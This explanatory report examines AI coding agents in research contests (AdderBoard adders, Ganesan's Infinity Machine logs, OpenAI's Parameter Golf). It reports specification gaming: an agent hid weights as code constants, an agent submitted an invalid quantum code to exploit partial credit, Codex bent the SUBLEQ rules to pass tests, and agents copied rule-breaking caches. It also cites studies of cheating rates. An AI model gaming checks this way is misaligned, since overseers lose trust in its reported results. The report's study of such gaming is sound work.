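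Codex clearly won by the prompt's measure, with a model about a quarter the size of the other agent's. But this is one result per agent, and a second pair of runs might have reversed the outcome.

### From 1,644 parameters to 57

Other people tried to beat these numbers. Liu called Claude Code's result "not bad" and responded with the 181-parameter convolutional model. When Data Party THU published its article, the smallest hand-coded adder had 121 parameters and the smallest trained one had 311. In March, Zarechnev described the 57-parameter trained adder.

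Some of this took a lot of patience. Data Party THU reports that the 311-parameter model stalled after 162,000 training steps with about 2,780 errors, and that three more rounds of fine-tuning reduced the errors to one. (The stated accuracy of 99.999% implies a test of about 100,000 sums, not the 10,000 that the article mentions.)

Entrants also built on each other's work. On Papailiopoulos's April board, five trained entries with 262 to 456 parameters, each from a different entrant, list the same scheme for sharing weights between keys and values. The 275-parameter entry is the 311-parameter model with the weakest components of its weight matrices removed. Zarechnev started from another entrant's design.

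So the later entrants, and any agents they used, had a much better starting point than Claude Code and Codex had in February. The fall from 1,644 parameters to 57 shows what a group of people and agents can do when everyone publishes their code, but we can't tell from it how far any one of them would have got alone.

### Which entries name an AI tool

The board has a column headed "Built with", where entrants can name the tools they used. These are the counts for April:

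| | Trained | Hand-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 19 | 21 |
| Entries that name an AI tool | 12 | 7 |
| Entrants who name one at least once | 6 of 11 | 4 of 13 |
| Smallest entry that names a tool | 62 | 33 |
| Smallest entry that leaves the column blank | 122 | 10 |
| Median size, tool named | 98 | 130 |
| Median size, column blank | 311 | 43 |

Of the 19 entries that name a tool, 18 list Claude Code or Codex. The other lists only "Gemini", which could mean an agent or a chat window.

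The seven smallest trained entries all list Claude Code, while the six smallest hand-coded entries list no agent. Taken at face value, this suggests that agents are better than people at training adders but worse at designing them by hand.

The leaderboard is weak evidence that entrants who credit AI tools train smaller models. Six of the seven smallest trained entries come from one entrant, tbukic, who credits Claude Code and a tool called SuperchargeAI each time. If we count only each entrant's best trained entry, the median is about 255 parameters for those who name a tool and 305 for those who don't. With eleven entrants, that difference could easily be chance.

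The hand-coded half depends on reading a blank in the agent column as "no agent", which is wrong for at least one entry. Codex wrote all of Arch222's *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder*, but the column is blank for Arch222's 31-parameter entry. *Addition Final* describes a 22-parameter handwritten adder "authored entirely with Codex" and reports no errors on 100,000 test sums. The April board doesn't list an adder of that size, which would have ranked fourth. The entrant Wonderfall credits Codex for adders with 121, 130 and 139 parameters but lists no agent for one with 27. Wonderfall may have designed that one unaided or may just not have filled in the column.

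Better evidence that agents can do the hand-coded task comes from Ganesan's study, in which the agent designed a 5-parameter adder in a single eight-minute run.

### What entrants say the agents did

Even an accurate "Built with" column would leave out how the work was divided. Zarechnev's adder, for example, has three different credits. The board names Claude Code and Codex, Zarechnev's code repository describes the model as made by him "with help from Claude", and the write-up lists Claude as an author.

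Litzenberger, by contrast, wrote his 36-parameter model himself, using an AI assistant for little more than boilerplate. In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, he recalls that the agents' results didn't impress him much, because he felt he could do a lot better. He once had Claude Code try some debugging, but he doesn't recall it solving any of the bugs. It seemed to focus more on "correcting" the odd things he was doing on purpose.

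That is easy to believe, because his model's steep positional slope, altered softmax and large negative bias would all look like mistakes to anyone who expected a normal transformer. But it is one person's memory of a small job, and he doesn't name the model version. An agent could also be bad at repairing someone else's strange design but good at producing its own.

He was also doing a different task from the agents, since he chose his weights by analysis and the original prompt told Claude Code and Codex to train theirs. The fair comparison for their models, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, is with the leaderboard's table of trained models, where nearly everyone who beat them had seen their results first.

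*Can You Train a Computer?* gives the fullest account of who did what, in a later experiment with the same two agents. Papailiopoulos asked Claude Code and Codex for a transformer that can run programs in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. The agents could train the weights or set them by hand, but they could not write the instruction's logic into the model's code.

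Both agents first tried ordinary training and failed, as one of Papailiopoulos's students had about two years earlier. Codex then passed the tests by breaking the rule a little at a time. It rounded results in code, fetched the relevant memory cells before the transformer received them, and hard-wired the decision to jump. Claude Code replaced standard attention with a different function and did the subtraction in plain Python. When Papailiopoulos asked whether this was a real transformer, Claude Code said it wasn't and rebuilt the model with standard parts and hand-set weights. The new version had four layers, compared with nine in the construction published by Papailiopoulos's research group, but it used a separate token for each of about 65,000 integers.

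In the second round he wanted a trained model and began to steer the agents. He sent Codex about 26 messages, most of them along the lines of "try a bigger model". He sent Claude Code 22, a few of which contained real ideas. The most important was to split numbers into bytes, which reduced the vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 256. Claude Code then trained a model with 4.9 million parameters that passed more than 99.5% of about 800 tests on unseen programs. Codex produced 27 versions over some 36 hours and never reached the 99% pass mark, but it was working with values of up to 8 million, while Claude Code's values went no higher than 128.

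Papailiopoulos writes that if he were reviewing this as a paper, he would reject the comparison between the agents as confounded. He suspects that Codex would have succeeded with the same help.

A leaderboard would list this experiment as one success credited to Claude Code and would not mention Codex. It also would not show that the central idea came from a professor who had been thinking about the problem for years. Counting his messages wouldn't show this either, since he sent fewer messages to the agent he helped more.

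### How a leaderboard hides failures

AdderBoard lists only successes. An agent that works on the problem overnight and produces nothing that qualifies doesn't get a row, and an agent's first success looks the same whether it took one run or a hundred.

Suppose an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of at least one success in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, ten runs give 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%.

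| Success rate per run | At least one success in 10 runs | At least one success in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | more than 99.9% |

An agent with a 3% success rate also has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once if somebody runs it 117 times. On the leaderboard, it would look the same as the 30% agent, but the difference would matter a great deal to anyone planning to rely on a single run.

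(The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If they all share something that decides the outcome, such as a badly worded prompt, then repeating them helps less, and in the extreme case ten runs are no better than one.)

Running an agent more times improves its best score as well as its chance of passing. Suppose two entrants use the same agent, one running it once and the other ten times, and each submits the smallest adder they get. Leaving ties aside, the second entrant has a ten in eleven chance of winning, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to produce the smallest adder. Outsiders don't know how many runs went into tbukic's six entries, or into the entries of people who submitted once. If people with more patience or computing power prefer a particular agent, that agent will look better than it is.

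The agents may also have changed between entries. Of the 19 entries that name a tool, only one gives a model version (GPT-5.2 Pro). "Claude Code" and "Codex" are product names, and the companies can replace the underlying model without changing the name.

Failed attempts are occasionally published. Data Party THU reports that when someone replaced the learned positions in the 491-parameter model with fixed sine waves, none of 56 random seeds succeeded. This puts the success rate for that setup below about 5%. We know less about the success rates of most successful entries. The article's conclusion that learned positions are crucial is too broad, because Zarechnev's 57-parameter model uses fixed sine waves, but the 56 failures are still useful to anyone working on the 491-parameter design.

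### What a log would need

To calculate a success rate, someone has to record every run when it starts. Asking successful entrants afterwards how many tries they needed would overstate the rate, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. Suppose many people use the agent with the 3% success rate and each gives up after ten failures. About 26% of them would get an entry, after 5.2 runs on average, so the agent would appear to succeed 19% of the time.

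Each record would need the exact model version, the prompt, the time and money allowed, and which earlier solutions the agent could see. It would also need a fixed definition of success, such as "qualifies with fewer than 100 parameters under this counting program". Agent runs and training runs should be counted separately, because an agent can try fifty random seeds within a single run and report the one that worked. The SUBLEQ experiment shows why human messages should be kept in full.

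Estimating the success rate precisely takes many runs. Three successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%, while thirty in a hundred narrow it to between 21% and 40%. A hundred runs are affordable at a few dollars each, but if each takes a day and a half, as Codex's work on SUBLEQ did, they add up to 150 days of running time.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, has reported how often people intervened in a different public contest, in which Claude and Codex tried to improve on the best existing optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training). It reports about 100 human interventions across the two agents, most of them checks on what an agent was doing. In one stage, every idea had to pass a novelty check, so that the agents couldn't just recombine the public leaderboard, published papers and their own earlier runs. Under that rule, they failed to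 improve on the baseline. AdderBoard has never had a stage like this, so we can't tell how much its agents would have achieved without other entrants' tricks.

Papailiopoulos, Bloom and colleagues have published a controlled version of the addition task on Harbor, a platform for testing AI agents. The agent must train a transformer to do multi-digit addition with high accuracy. A Harbor task packages the instructions, computing environment and checking program together, so anyone can give several agents the same job many times and count the failures. The task's listing has no results by model so far.

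Dozens of working adders have been public on the leaderboard since early 2026, many with complete code, so a newer model may have seen them in training even if it has no internet access during the test. A high success rate could then mean either that the agent is good at research or that it remembers the answer. One way to check is to give the same agents a variant with no leaderboard, such as subtraction in base 7, and measure how far the success rate falls.

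## Logged agent runs on problems with exact checkers

AdderBoard records agents' successes but not how often they failed. Ganesan's Infinity Machine, the system behind the 5-parameter adder, kept a log of its runs on a range of problems, most with answers that a program can check exactly. The log includes the runs that failed and those that raised the score without doing the task.

### How the system runs an agent

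The software has a fixed part, which holds the scorers, hidden data, archive of solutions and budget, and an editable part, which holds the agents' instructions, tools and accumulated advice. Agents work in containers, isolated environments that give them the editable part and the public data but nothing from the fixed part, so they can't read the hidden data or change their own scores. By default they have no internet access.

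Each run gets task notes, a starting solution and a named strategy. "Aggressive rewrite", for example, means replacing the core algorithm, while "conservative" means making one safe improvement. A spending cap, normally $4, can end a run at any step, so agents have to save their best solution as they go.

To choose a starting solution, the software gives every solution in the archive the weight

σ(10(s − m)) / (1 + c)

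where s is its public score between 0 and 1, m is the average of the top three scores, c is the number of runs that have already built on it, and σ is the sigmoid function from the adder's carry gate. A solution with a score of m has a weight of 0.5 if nothing has built on it yet and 0.125 after three runs. One that scores 0.3 lower starts at 0.047. High scorers get most of the attention, which is a good idea only if the scorer is right.

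Agents see only the public score. If a task has hidden data, a private score on that data determines which results count. In a route-planning task, the private score came from maps that the agents never saw. Most exact problems have no hidden data, so the private score is just the same checker run a second time. For example, a checker can test directly whether a circuit prepares the required quantum state. Results on these problems are therefore meaningful only if the scorer measures the right thing.

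### From five parameters to one

The agent produced the 5-parameter adder in an eight-minute run with no starting solution. The adder's first test timed out after two minutes because the software started 12 processor threads for each tiny calculation. The agent switched to a single thread, and the adder passed.

The next session had four runs and cost $0.89 in total. Within two and a half minutes, an agent reported a one-parameter adder. It had moved four of the five weights from the parameter list into the Python code as constants. A comment described one of them as "not a weight", but the model did exactly the same arithmetic as before.

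In its final message, under the heading "Review risk", the agent listed the four constants and warned that a human reviewer "could read that as weights hidden in the architecture". Ganesan then changed the counter to include constants that act as weights, and the count went back to five.

The disclosure is useful, but the agent made it because the system asks for review risks. It shows that the agent could recognise the problem and describe it accurately, but not whether it would have volunteered the warning. The agent also submitted the model anyway. By contrast, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most models in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute would not admit to having done anything wrong when asked afterwards.

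According to Ganesan, the AdderBoard score had already reached its maximum at six parameters, so going from five to one should not have raised it. Yet two of the four runs appear in the log as having beaten their starting solution by gaming. Presumably the scoring scale changed between sessions.

An agent also gamed the scorer on a problem about quantum codes. A quantum code stores information in several qubits so that errors can be detected, and its size, K, measures how much it can store. For seven qubits and a particular level of protection, the largest possible K is known to be between 24 and 26. The scorer gave 0.80 to a confirmed code with K = 24. To guide the search, it also gave partial credit to failed attempts at K = 25, depending on how far they were from a true code, which has an error of practically zero. The agent submitted an attempt that had an error of 0.072, and so wasn't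 a code, but it got 0.8127.

After Ganesan's fix, the scorer gives partial credit only when the error is below 0.01. A near miss with a small enough error would presumably still outrank a real code, which is a risk with any scorer that gives points for almost solving an exact problem.

Ganesan credits hidden data and careful testing of the scorers, rather than better prompts, with keeping the agents from cheating. Only testing the scorers could have helped in these two incidents. The AdderBoard scorer did use a hidden random seed, but the one-parameter model got every hidden sum right because it could add correctly; the error was in how its parameters were counted.

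### Could the agent have known the answer?

The task text contained only the rules, but the agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, may have seen some of the board's published adders in training. Ganesan gives no training cutoff for the model and reports no test for remembered solutions.

The agent can't have copied a 5-parameter entry from the board, because the board didn't have one. But earlier entries had used the same repeating positional code, N8python's adder had the same test for carries, and circles were familiar from research on how networks do arithmetic. The agent may have worked all of this out from the rules or combined pieces it had seen. The 6-parameter design from the parallel run shows some flexibility but fits either explanation.

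The existence claim holds if the model adds correctly and the count is right, wherever the idea came from. But the idea's origin does affect how much we can learn from the run about the agent's research ability, since combining known tricks in eight minutes is less impressive than inventing them.

A partial test would be to prompt the model, without tools, to describe the smallest known adders. If it reproduces the 10-parameter entry's weights, they were in its training data, but a failure to reproduce them proves little, because a model may use an idea without being able to attribute it to a source. A stronger test would repeat the session with a model trained before AdderBoard began.

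Memory is less of a concern when the starting solution is the published record, as it was on several of the quantum problems. A better object can't be a copy of that record, but it may still add nothing to what is already known. On one problem, the agents had to find the highest noise level at which they could show that a quantum channel can carry secret messages. They reached 0.284668, well above the 0.259824 certified in the catalogue. Ganesan then found that existing papers on quantum cryptography already implied about 0.2915. The new solutions are valid explicit examples, but the catalogue was out of date, and a checker that compares a number with a catalogue can't detect that.

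### What happened in 104 runs

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the starting solution | 39 | 37.5% |
| Matched it | 58 | 55.8% |
| Did worse | 2 | 1.9% |
| Produced nothing valid | 5 | 4.8% |

The 8 successes that depended on a faulty scorer were the two AdderBoard runs, the seven-qubit run, and five runs on an astronomy task. Without them, 31 successes remain, or 30%. Ganesan's summary that seven in ten runs did not beat their starting solution is correct only if those 8 are excluded. Of the five runs that produced nothing valid, four stopped because the cloud account had reached its spending limit. Three more runs ended before the system could score them and are not included in the total.

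The run that produced the 5-parameter adder isn't in the table either, because it took place in an earlier project. The 27 logged sessions add up to 104 runs without it, so a success rate based on those runs leaves out the best-known success and any failures from that first session.

The 30% is an average over very different tasks, and the same agent could have scored 10% or 60% on a different mix of problems. On four of the mathematical problems, the agents made 28 runs and never improved on the published record. On six other problems, 16 of 47 scored solutions set a new best for the project. None of those 16 came from the third round of a session, though a later chip-design project made its largest gain in a third round. Beating the starting solution also means much more when that solution is a record that specialists have worked on than when it is a routine baseline.

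The log also shows how a faulty scorer can mislead the system itself. The software rewards a strategy when a run using it beats its starting solution, and then chooses that strategy more often. Over the first 16 runs, the "data structure" strategy had an average reward of 0.4 across five runs, and every other strategy had zero. Ganesan calls these data "unambiguous", but an average of 0.4 over five runs means two successes, and these appear to be the two gamed AdderBoard runs, which fall within the same 16 and count as successes. If so, the software's preference for "data structure" at that point came entirely from runs in which the agents hid the weights.

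### Agents that returned what they were given

In some of the 58 runs that matched their starting solution, the agent searched hard and found nothing better. In at least 10 others, it returned the starting solution essentially unchanged. Both kinds of run have the same score, so they can be told apart only by reading the notebooks.

The "conservative" strategy, which calls for one safe improvement, caused several of these. When the starting solution is already a world record, the safest choice is to do nothing. For related reasons, two of the six agents in a session on another quantum problem did no search. One correctly called the task an open research problem, and the other spent its run "hardening" a solution that was already correct.

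The goal in that problem is to write a particular seven-qubit state as a sum of as few easily simulated states as possible. The best known answer used 12. After the failed session, Ganesan replaced the strategies with ones written for mathematics, such as "structured construction". In the next session, an agent built a collection of several hundred symmetric states, searched it for small combinations, and found one with ten states, which exact algebra confirms. This suggests that the instructions caused some of the earlier failures, although with so few runs, luck could explain part of the difference.

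Some agents declined to search even under the new strategies. While looking for a smaller sorting network, one considered trying every way to remove two comparators from the 180-comparator record and insert one. It estimated that this would produce a billion candidates, decided that checking them was beyond its budget, and stopped. It was right if it had to use an ordinary checking program, which handled about 52,000 candidates a second on each core and would have needed well over an hour on four cores. But another agent in the same round had written a filter that first tested each candidate on inputs that earlier candidates had failed to sort. This raised the speed to about 300,000 candidates a second per core, enough to check a billion on four cores in roughly 14 minutes. The two agents were working in parallel and couldn't see each other's notes.

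### An object found, its structure missed

One problem concerns a channel that, with probability p, replaces a qutrit (a quantum system with three levels instead of a qubit's two) with pure noise. The task is to find an input that provably lets quantum information through at as large a p as possible. The catalogue listed p = 0.287087.

In the first session, an agent found an input of four qutrits that works up to 0.289205. In the second session, an agent noticed that smaller inputs did better. It tried three qutrits and then two, and reached 0.2910672. All 25 random restarts ended at the same value.

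The agent didn't notice that its two-qutrit state is two independent copies of a one-qutrit state. Ganesan discovered this by calculating the state of each qutrit separately. Each qutrit uses only two of its three levels, which explains why the input is good. If the receiver finds a qutrit in the unused level, there must have been noise, so the receiver can detect some of the errors. The structure also gives an exact formula for the threshold, and the same method works for systems with more levels, in every case checked up to 64. In two later runs, the agent noticed that the state was spread evenly over part of the space, but it didn't recognize the two copies in either run.

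The agent's number was right without any of this, and a 50-digit calculation certifies it. The checker rewarded only a larger p, so an agent would have gained nothing by stopping to understand its answer. The structure also changes how the result should be described. An input of one qutrit is simple enough that specialists may already know the result, so Ganesan does not claim priority.

### Three runs without a human

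Ganesan chose the problems and wrote the scorers in the projects described so far, but agents did both in three later runs. One agent picked an open problem and wrote a checker, a scale for the score and some test cases with known answers, which the fixed software ran. A second agent then looked for errors in the task and tried to build invalid solutions that the checker would accept. If the task passed, six agents searched for a better solution, another wrote its own checker from the problem statement alone, and a last one wrote the report.

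| Problem | Record | Best valid result | Closest miss | Agents that ran no new search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-deletion code, 16 bits | 223 words | 223 words | none reported | 2 of 6 | $9.86 |
| Sorting network, 31 inputs | 180 comparators | 180 comparators | 179, failing on one input | 2 of 6 | $7.59 |
| Mixed code, 4 binary and 5 ternary symbols | 186 words | 186 words | 189, with one pair of three-word blocks in conflict | 0 of 6 | $9.97 |

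The first problem is to find as many 16-bit words as possible such that the receiver can still tell which word was sent after the channel drops any two bits. The agent that set up the task found a 2026 paper with a record of 215 words. The auditing agent also checked a public leaderboard and found a code with 223 words, which it downloaded and verified. It rejected the task, and the first agent rewrote it with the correct record.

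Ganesan writes that, without the audit, the system would have rediscovered a public code and falsely reported it as a discovery. That is plausible but too definite, because the search would have started from a code with 208 words, and nobody tested whether the agents could have got from there to 216. The audit did remove the risk, by covering somewhere the first agent hadn't looked.

The second run had a fault that every check missed. A sorting network is better if it has fewer comparators, so the agent that set up the task meant to score a network with n comparators as (186 − n)/11. It entered the ends of the range in the wrong order, so the software computed (n − 175)/11.

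| Comparators | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (would be a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |

The test cases checked whether the program counted comparators correctly, but not whether fewer comparators got a higher score. The auditing agent described the scale as its author intended it. The agent writing the report noticed that the record scored 0.545 in the audit and 0.4545 in the archive, but didn't work out why.

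This error could have hidden a discovery. If an agent had found a valid network with 179 comparators, the system would have scored it below the 180-comparator network and used the larger one in the final check and report. A test that better solutions get higher scores would have caught the error. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on the chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent ran.

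The reversed scale also made cheating easy. Adding six useless comparators to the record network would have raised its score from 0.455 to 1. No agent did this, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the agents were following the written goal, but they may never have looked at how the scale worked.

The third problem is another code, with a record that dates from 1998. The near miss with 189 words was less close than it sounds, because its words came in blocks of three and resolving the conflict meant dropping a whole block, which brought the total back to 186. The literature check was the weak point. Two research databases were limiting requests, so the agents had to rely on the record table alone. The report mentioned this and the possibility of a newer paper.

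All three reports correctly described the result as a tie, and the independent checkers agreed with the results. Three honest reports, like Zarechnev's three successful seeds, are too few to establish a high rate. There was also little room for exaggeration, because a program had already computed both the result and the record.

### How much was the operator's doing

The task notes that Ganesan updated between sessions also included ideas to try. Four of the successes came from a change in how an agent represented the problem. For two of them, including the collection of symmetric states, the notes had already listed the idea as untried. Agents came up with the idea themselves for the other two, the shrinking qutrit input and a circuit for preparing a 23-qubit state. For the circuit, an agent counted errors in a new way and found a version with 44 gates in six layers, two fewer layers than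 the published 44-gate circuit. Even in the autonomous mode, Ganesan chose the record tables for the second and third runs, after five research agents had surveyed quiet areas where an improvement looked possible.

Self-improvement played no part in these results, although the system is described as self-improving. It wrote one set of lessons from its first 16 runs. With these lessons, its score on test tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, but its costs doubled, so the software rejected the change under its own cost rule.

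Ganesan acknowledges that the work relied on one operator and one model, without repeated sessions, and that several of the problems were included because they looked suited to automated search. The success rate therefore isn't representative of research problems in general.

### Similar systems

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², from which Ganesan took the idea of separate public and private scores. In AIDE², one agent repeatedly rewrites another agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it improves the second agent's results on hidden data. The system accepted 7 of 99 rewrites in the main run, which lasted eight days. It accepted four and two in two further runs, which gives some evidence of how much repeated runs differ.

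They also measured reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors and could see only how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into real training code to measure how much of the speedup remained. The original agent gamed the measure in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final one in 12 (32%), and an agent that people had developed over two years in 15 (39%). The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance. This method can also count an honest failure as gaming, since a program may run faster in isolation but not in real training code without any intent to exploit the test.

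Srikanth and colleagues point out that the final agent repaired a broken scorer when it could have exploited it. One failed test case had been crashing the scoring of all the others, and the agent patched this. The fix was sensible, but it would also tend to raise the agent's own score, so it isn't evidence of what the agent would do when honesty would lower that score. Two of Ganesan's agents provide a slightly better example. They found that a checker supplied for testing their work crashed because of unfilled placeholders, and they worked around the problem and reported it.

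The formula for choosing starting solutions comes partly from Hyra, a research agent that the Chinese company Tencent released in July 2026. 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes it as built for scientific and engineering tasks with measurable performance. According to Ganesan, Hyra's developers also saw agents exploit weak scorers, and Hyra allows the scorer to change during a search. This gives the system a chance to close a loophole once someone finds it, but makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare.

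### How often agents cheat on other tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its definition of cheating covers tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

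Leaving out the astronomy and language-model tasks, 78 of Ganesan's 104 runs were on problems with exact checkers, and 3 of those (3.8%) raised their score by gaming. Two of the three were among the four runs on AdderBoard, one was among the ten on the seven-qubit code, and there were none in the other 64. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a similar rate, 4.1%, for Claude Opus 5.5, which is one of the better models on this list and from the same family as Ganesan's agents. The similarity is meaningless, because the rate depends on how many of the scorers have a loophole that an agent can find, as well as on the agent.

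The same goes for any comparison between test suites. The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. For the institute's cybersecurity tests, which had 475 runs per model, The Next Web gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The sampling error on each rate is about three percentage points either way, so these three models are hard to tell apart. Gray Swan's range, from 0.8% to 62.8%, is far too wide to be explained by sampling error, so the choice of model clearly matters a great deal. We still can't use either set of figures to predict how often a given model would hide weights in an adder's code.

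When a system passes solutions from one agent to the next, agents can copy each other's cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with no earlier work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among agents that hadn't.

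The Infinity Machine gives its highest-scoring solutions to later agents, so one gamed solution can become the starting point for the rest of a session. It isn't clear whether the second gamed AdderBoard run found the trick independently or inherited it. Vaid's results suggest that an operator who fixes a scorer should then remove the gamed solutions from the archive, because agents may copy them even if they are marked invalid.

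A contest to build small adders would be a good way to measure gaming directly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately builds loopholes into programming tasks, designed so that software can detect when an agent uses one. An adder contest could do the same by giving some agents a counter that ignores constants in the code and others a strict one, with everything else unchanged. A program could then compare the two counts for every submission to show how often agents use the loophole, and reading their final messages would show how often they mention it without being asked.

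## Parameter Golf: a larger contest scored on held-out text

Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in spring 2026, scored small language models on how badly they predicted web text that they had not trained on. An adder gets each sum right or wrong, but in this contest two runs of the same code give slightly different scores, even without cheating, and nobody knows what the best possible score is.

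Entrants had to fit their code and compressed weights into 16 MB, so the limit was closer to description length than to a parameter count. Under the contest's guide, record submissions could use up to ten minutes for training on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and ten more for evaluation. The evaluation text was a fixed set of 50,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

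The score is in bits per byte. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token costs −log₂ p bits, and

bits per byte = (total cost of all tokens) / (number of bytes in the text)

For example, if a model gives a four-byte token a probability of 1/16, the token takes 4 bits to encode, or 1 bit per byte. Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models that split text into different tokens. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, equivalent to giving each correct byte a probability of 43%. The final record, 1.0565, corresponds to 48%.

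### How the score fell

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks, though the official terms set a period of about six weeks, from 18 March to 30 April. The vast majority of participants mentioned using coding agents.

In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) collected all 2,037 pull requests and found scores for 1,478 separate entries. They dropped 48 with scores below 0.9, which they suspected had trained on the evaluation text, and called the other 1,430 clean. Only 61 scores came from OpenAI's verified leaderboard, and entrants reported nearly all the rest themselves.

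The best verified score in this data fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 (13.6%). Over 60% of the fall came in the first six days, partly because the starting model had easy faults to fix. It scored text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so it had almost no context for the first tokens of each block. Participants instead moved a window forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032, nearly a fifth of the total fall, without changing the model.

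Storing weights in 6 bits instead of 8 freed about 4 MB for a larger network. Later entries used a bigger vocabulary and ran some layers more than once. Many also used test-time training, in which the model keeps learning from the evaluation text. The rules allow this if the model is scored on each passage before learning from it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe the reverse order, which would break the rules, but OpenAI describes a valid entry that was scored on each passage first.

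### Impossible scores

A language model has to give every possible next token a probability before it sees which one appears, and these probabilities must add up to 1. Some entries broke this rule with n-gram caches, which are tables of the tokens that have followed each short sequence so far.

The entry *Record* (RoyiRa, 2026) scored 0.1003, equivalent to giving each correct byte a probability of 93%. Without its cache and test-time training, the same model scored 1.1271. An organiser disallowed the entry because the cache used the true next token to set the probabilities and did not make them sum to 1.

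Suppose a program reports a probability of 0.9 for whichever letter comes next in a text that uses only two letters. It would score 0.15 bits per letter without predicting anything. Its probabilities for the two letters would add up to 1.8 instead of 1, but a scorer that looks only at the correct letter's probability wouldn't detect this.

RoyiRa's runs with three random seeds scored 0.1003, 0.1002 and 0.1003. Repeated runs check whether a score was due to luck, and these agreed so closely because all three had the same fault.

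*Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU* (Idan3011, 2026) reported a score of 0.2722 with a similar cache, then 0.3922 after Idan3011 tried to correct the probabilities. Another participant reran it with the correction done properly and got 1.5134, which is worse than both the starting model and the 1.1478 that Idan3011's model scored without the cache. Idan3011 closed the entry.

The lowest score claimed on OpenAI's *Pull requests* page in late March was 0.00000035 bits per byte. At that rate, the whole evaluation text, about 150 million bytes, would take 53 bits to encode.

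### How agents spread good and bad ideas

According to OpenAI, many submissions were small changes to the leading entries. Good ideas spread quickly this way, but so did invalid ones, because agents copied and built on rule-breaking entries with unusually strong scores. For instance, two days after RoyiRa's entry appeared, another participant added its phrase cache to their own code. The commit message, which names Claude as a co-author, calls the idea "proven" and "legal".

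The same habit also produced real records. In a commit that appears in the discussion under cocohearts (2026), *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix*, the entrant alertcat describes four research agents reading more than 30 open pull requests. Someone had dismissed one idea, a change to how the model limits its output scores, after a failed test. According to the notes, that test used a different base and settings. Alertcat added the change to a newer combination of techniques and took the record with a score of 1.0594.

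A fault in how a language model's probabilities are computed can lower the loss on every token at once, which makes the model look better than it is. Agents that choose what to copy by score will then pick the faulty entry first. In an addition contest, an adder that gets a sum wrong loses credit for that sum, and anyone can confirm the mistake by hand. A loophole in how parameters are counted can also spread from agent to agent, but it doesn't change whether the adder's answers are correct.

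### What each technique contributed

Paudel and Sheshappanavar searched the entries for keywords that identify 84 techniques. For each technique, they subtracted the average score of entries with it from the average score of entries without it, so a positive number means entries with the technique did better.

These differences are far too large to be the techniques' own effects. The largest is 0.180, for n-gram backoff, which is more than the whole verified improvement of 0.166. The difference for Brotli, which is just a file compressor, is 0.149. Entrants adopted Brotli after many other improvements, so the comparison is largely between late entries and early ones.

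To reduce this problem, Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the calculation using only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10.

| Technique | Entries | Difference, all entries | Difference, entries below 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram backoff (falls back to shorter sequences) | 28 | 0.180 | 0.080 |
| GPTQ (careful rounding of trained weights) | 664 | 0.155 | slightly negative |
| Brotli | 310 | 0.149 | slightly negative |
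| Byte mixture (n-gram predictions for single bytes) | 57 | 0.111 | 0.025 to 0.032 |
| Running layers more than once | 405 | 0.079 | slightly negative |
| Gated DeltaNet (a replacement for attention) | 50 | 0.076 | 0.025 to 0.032 |

Nearly all the other differences also shrank towards zero. Timing explains much of this, but selecting entries by score also shrinks real effects. Suppose a technique always lowers the score by 0.03, turning 1.09 into 1.06 and 1.12 into 1.09. The cutoff removes the entry at 1.12, and the measured difference drops to 0.015. So a value near zero in the last column doesn't show that a technique is useless.

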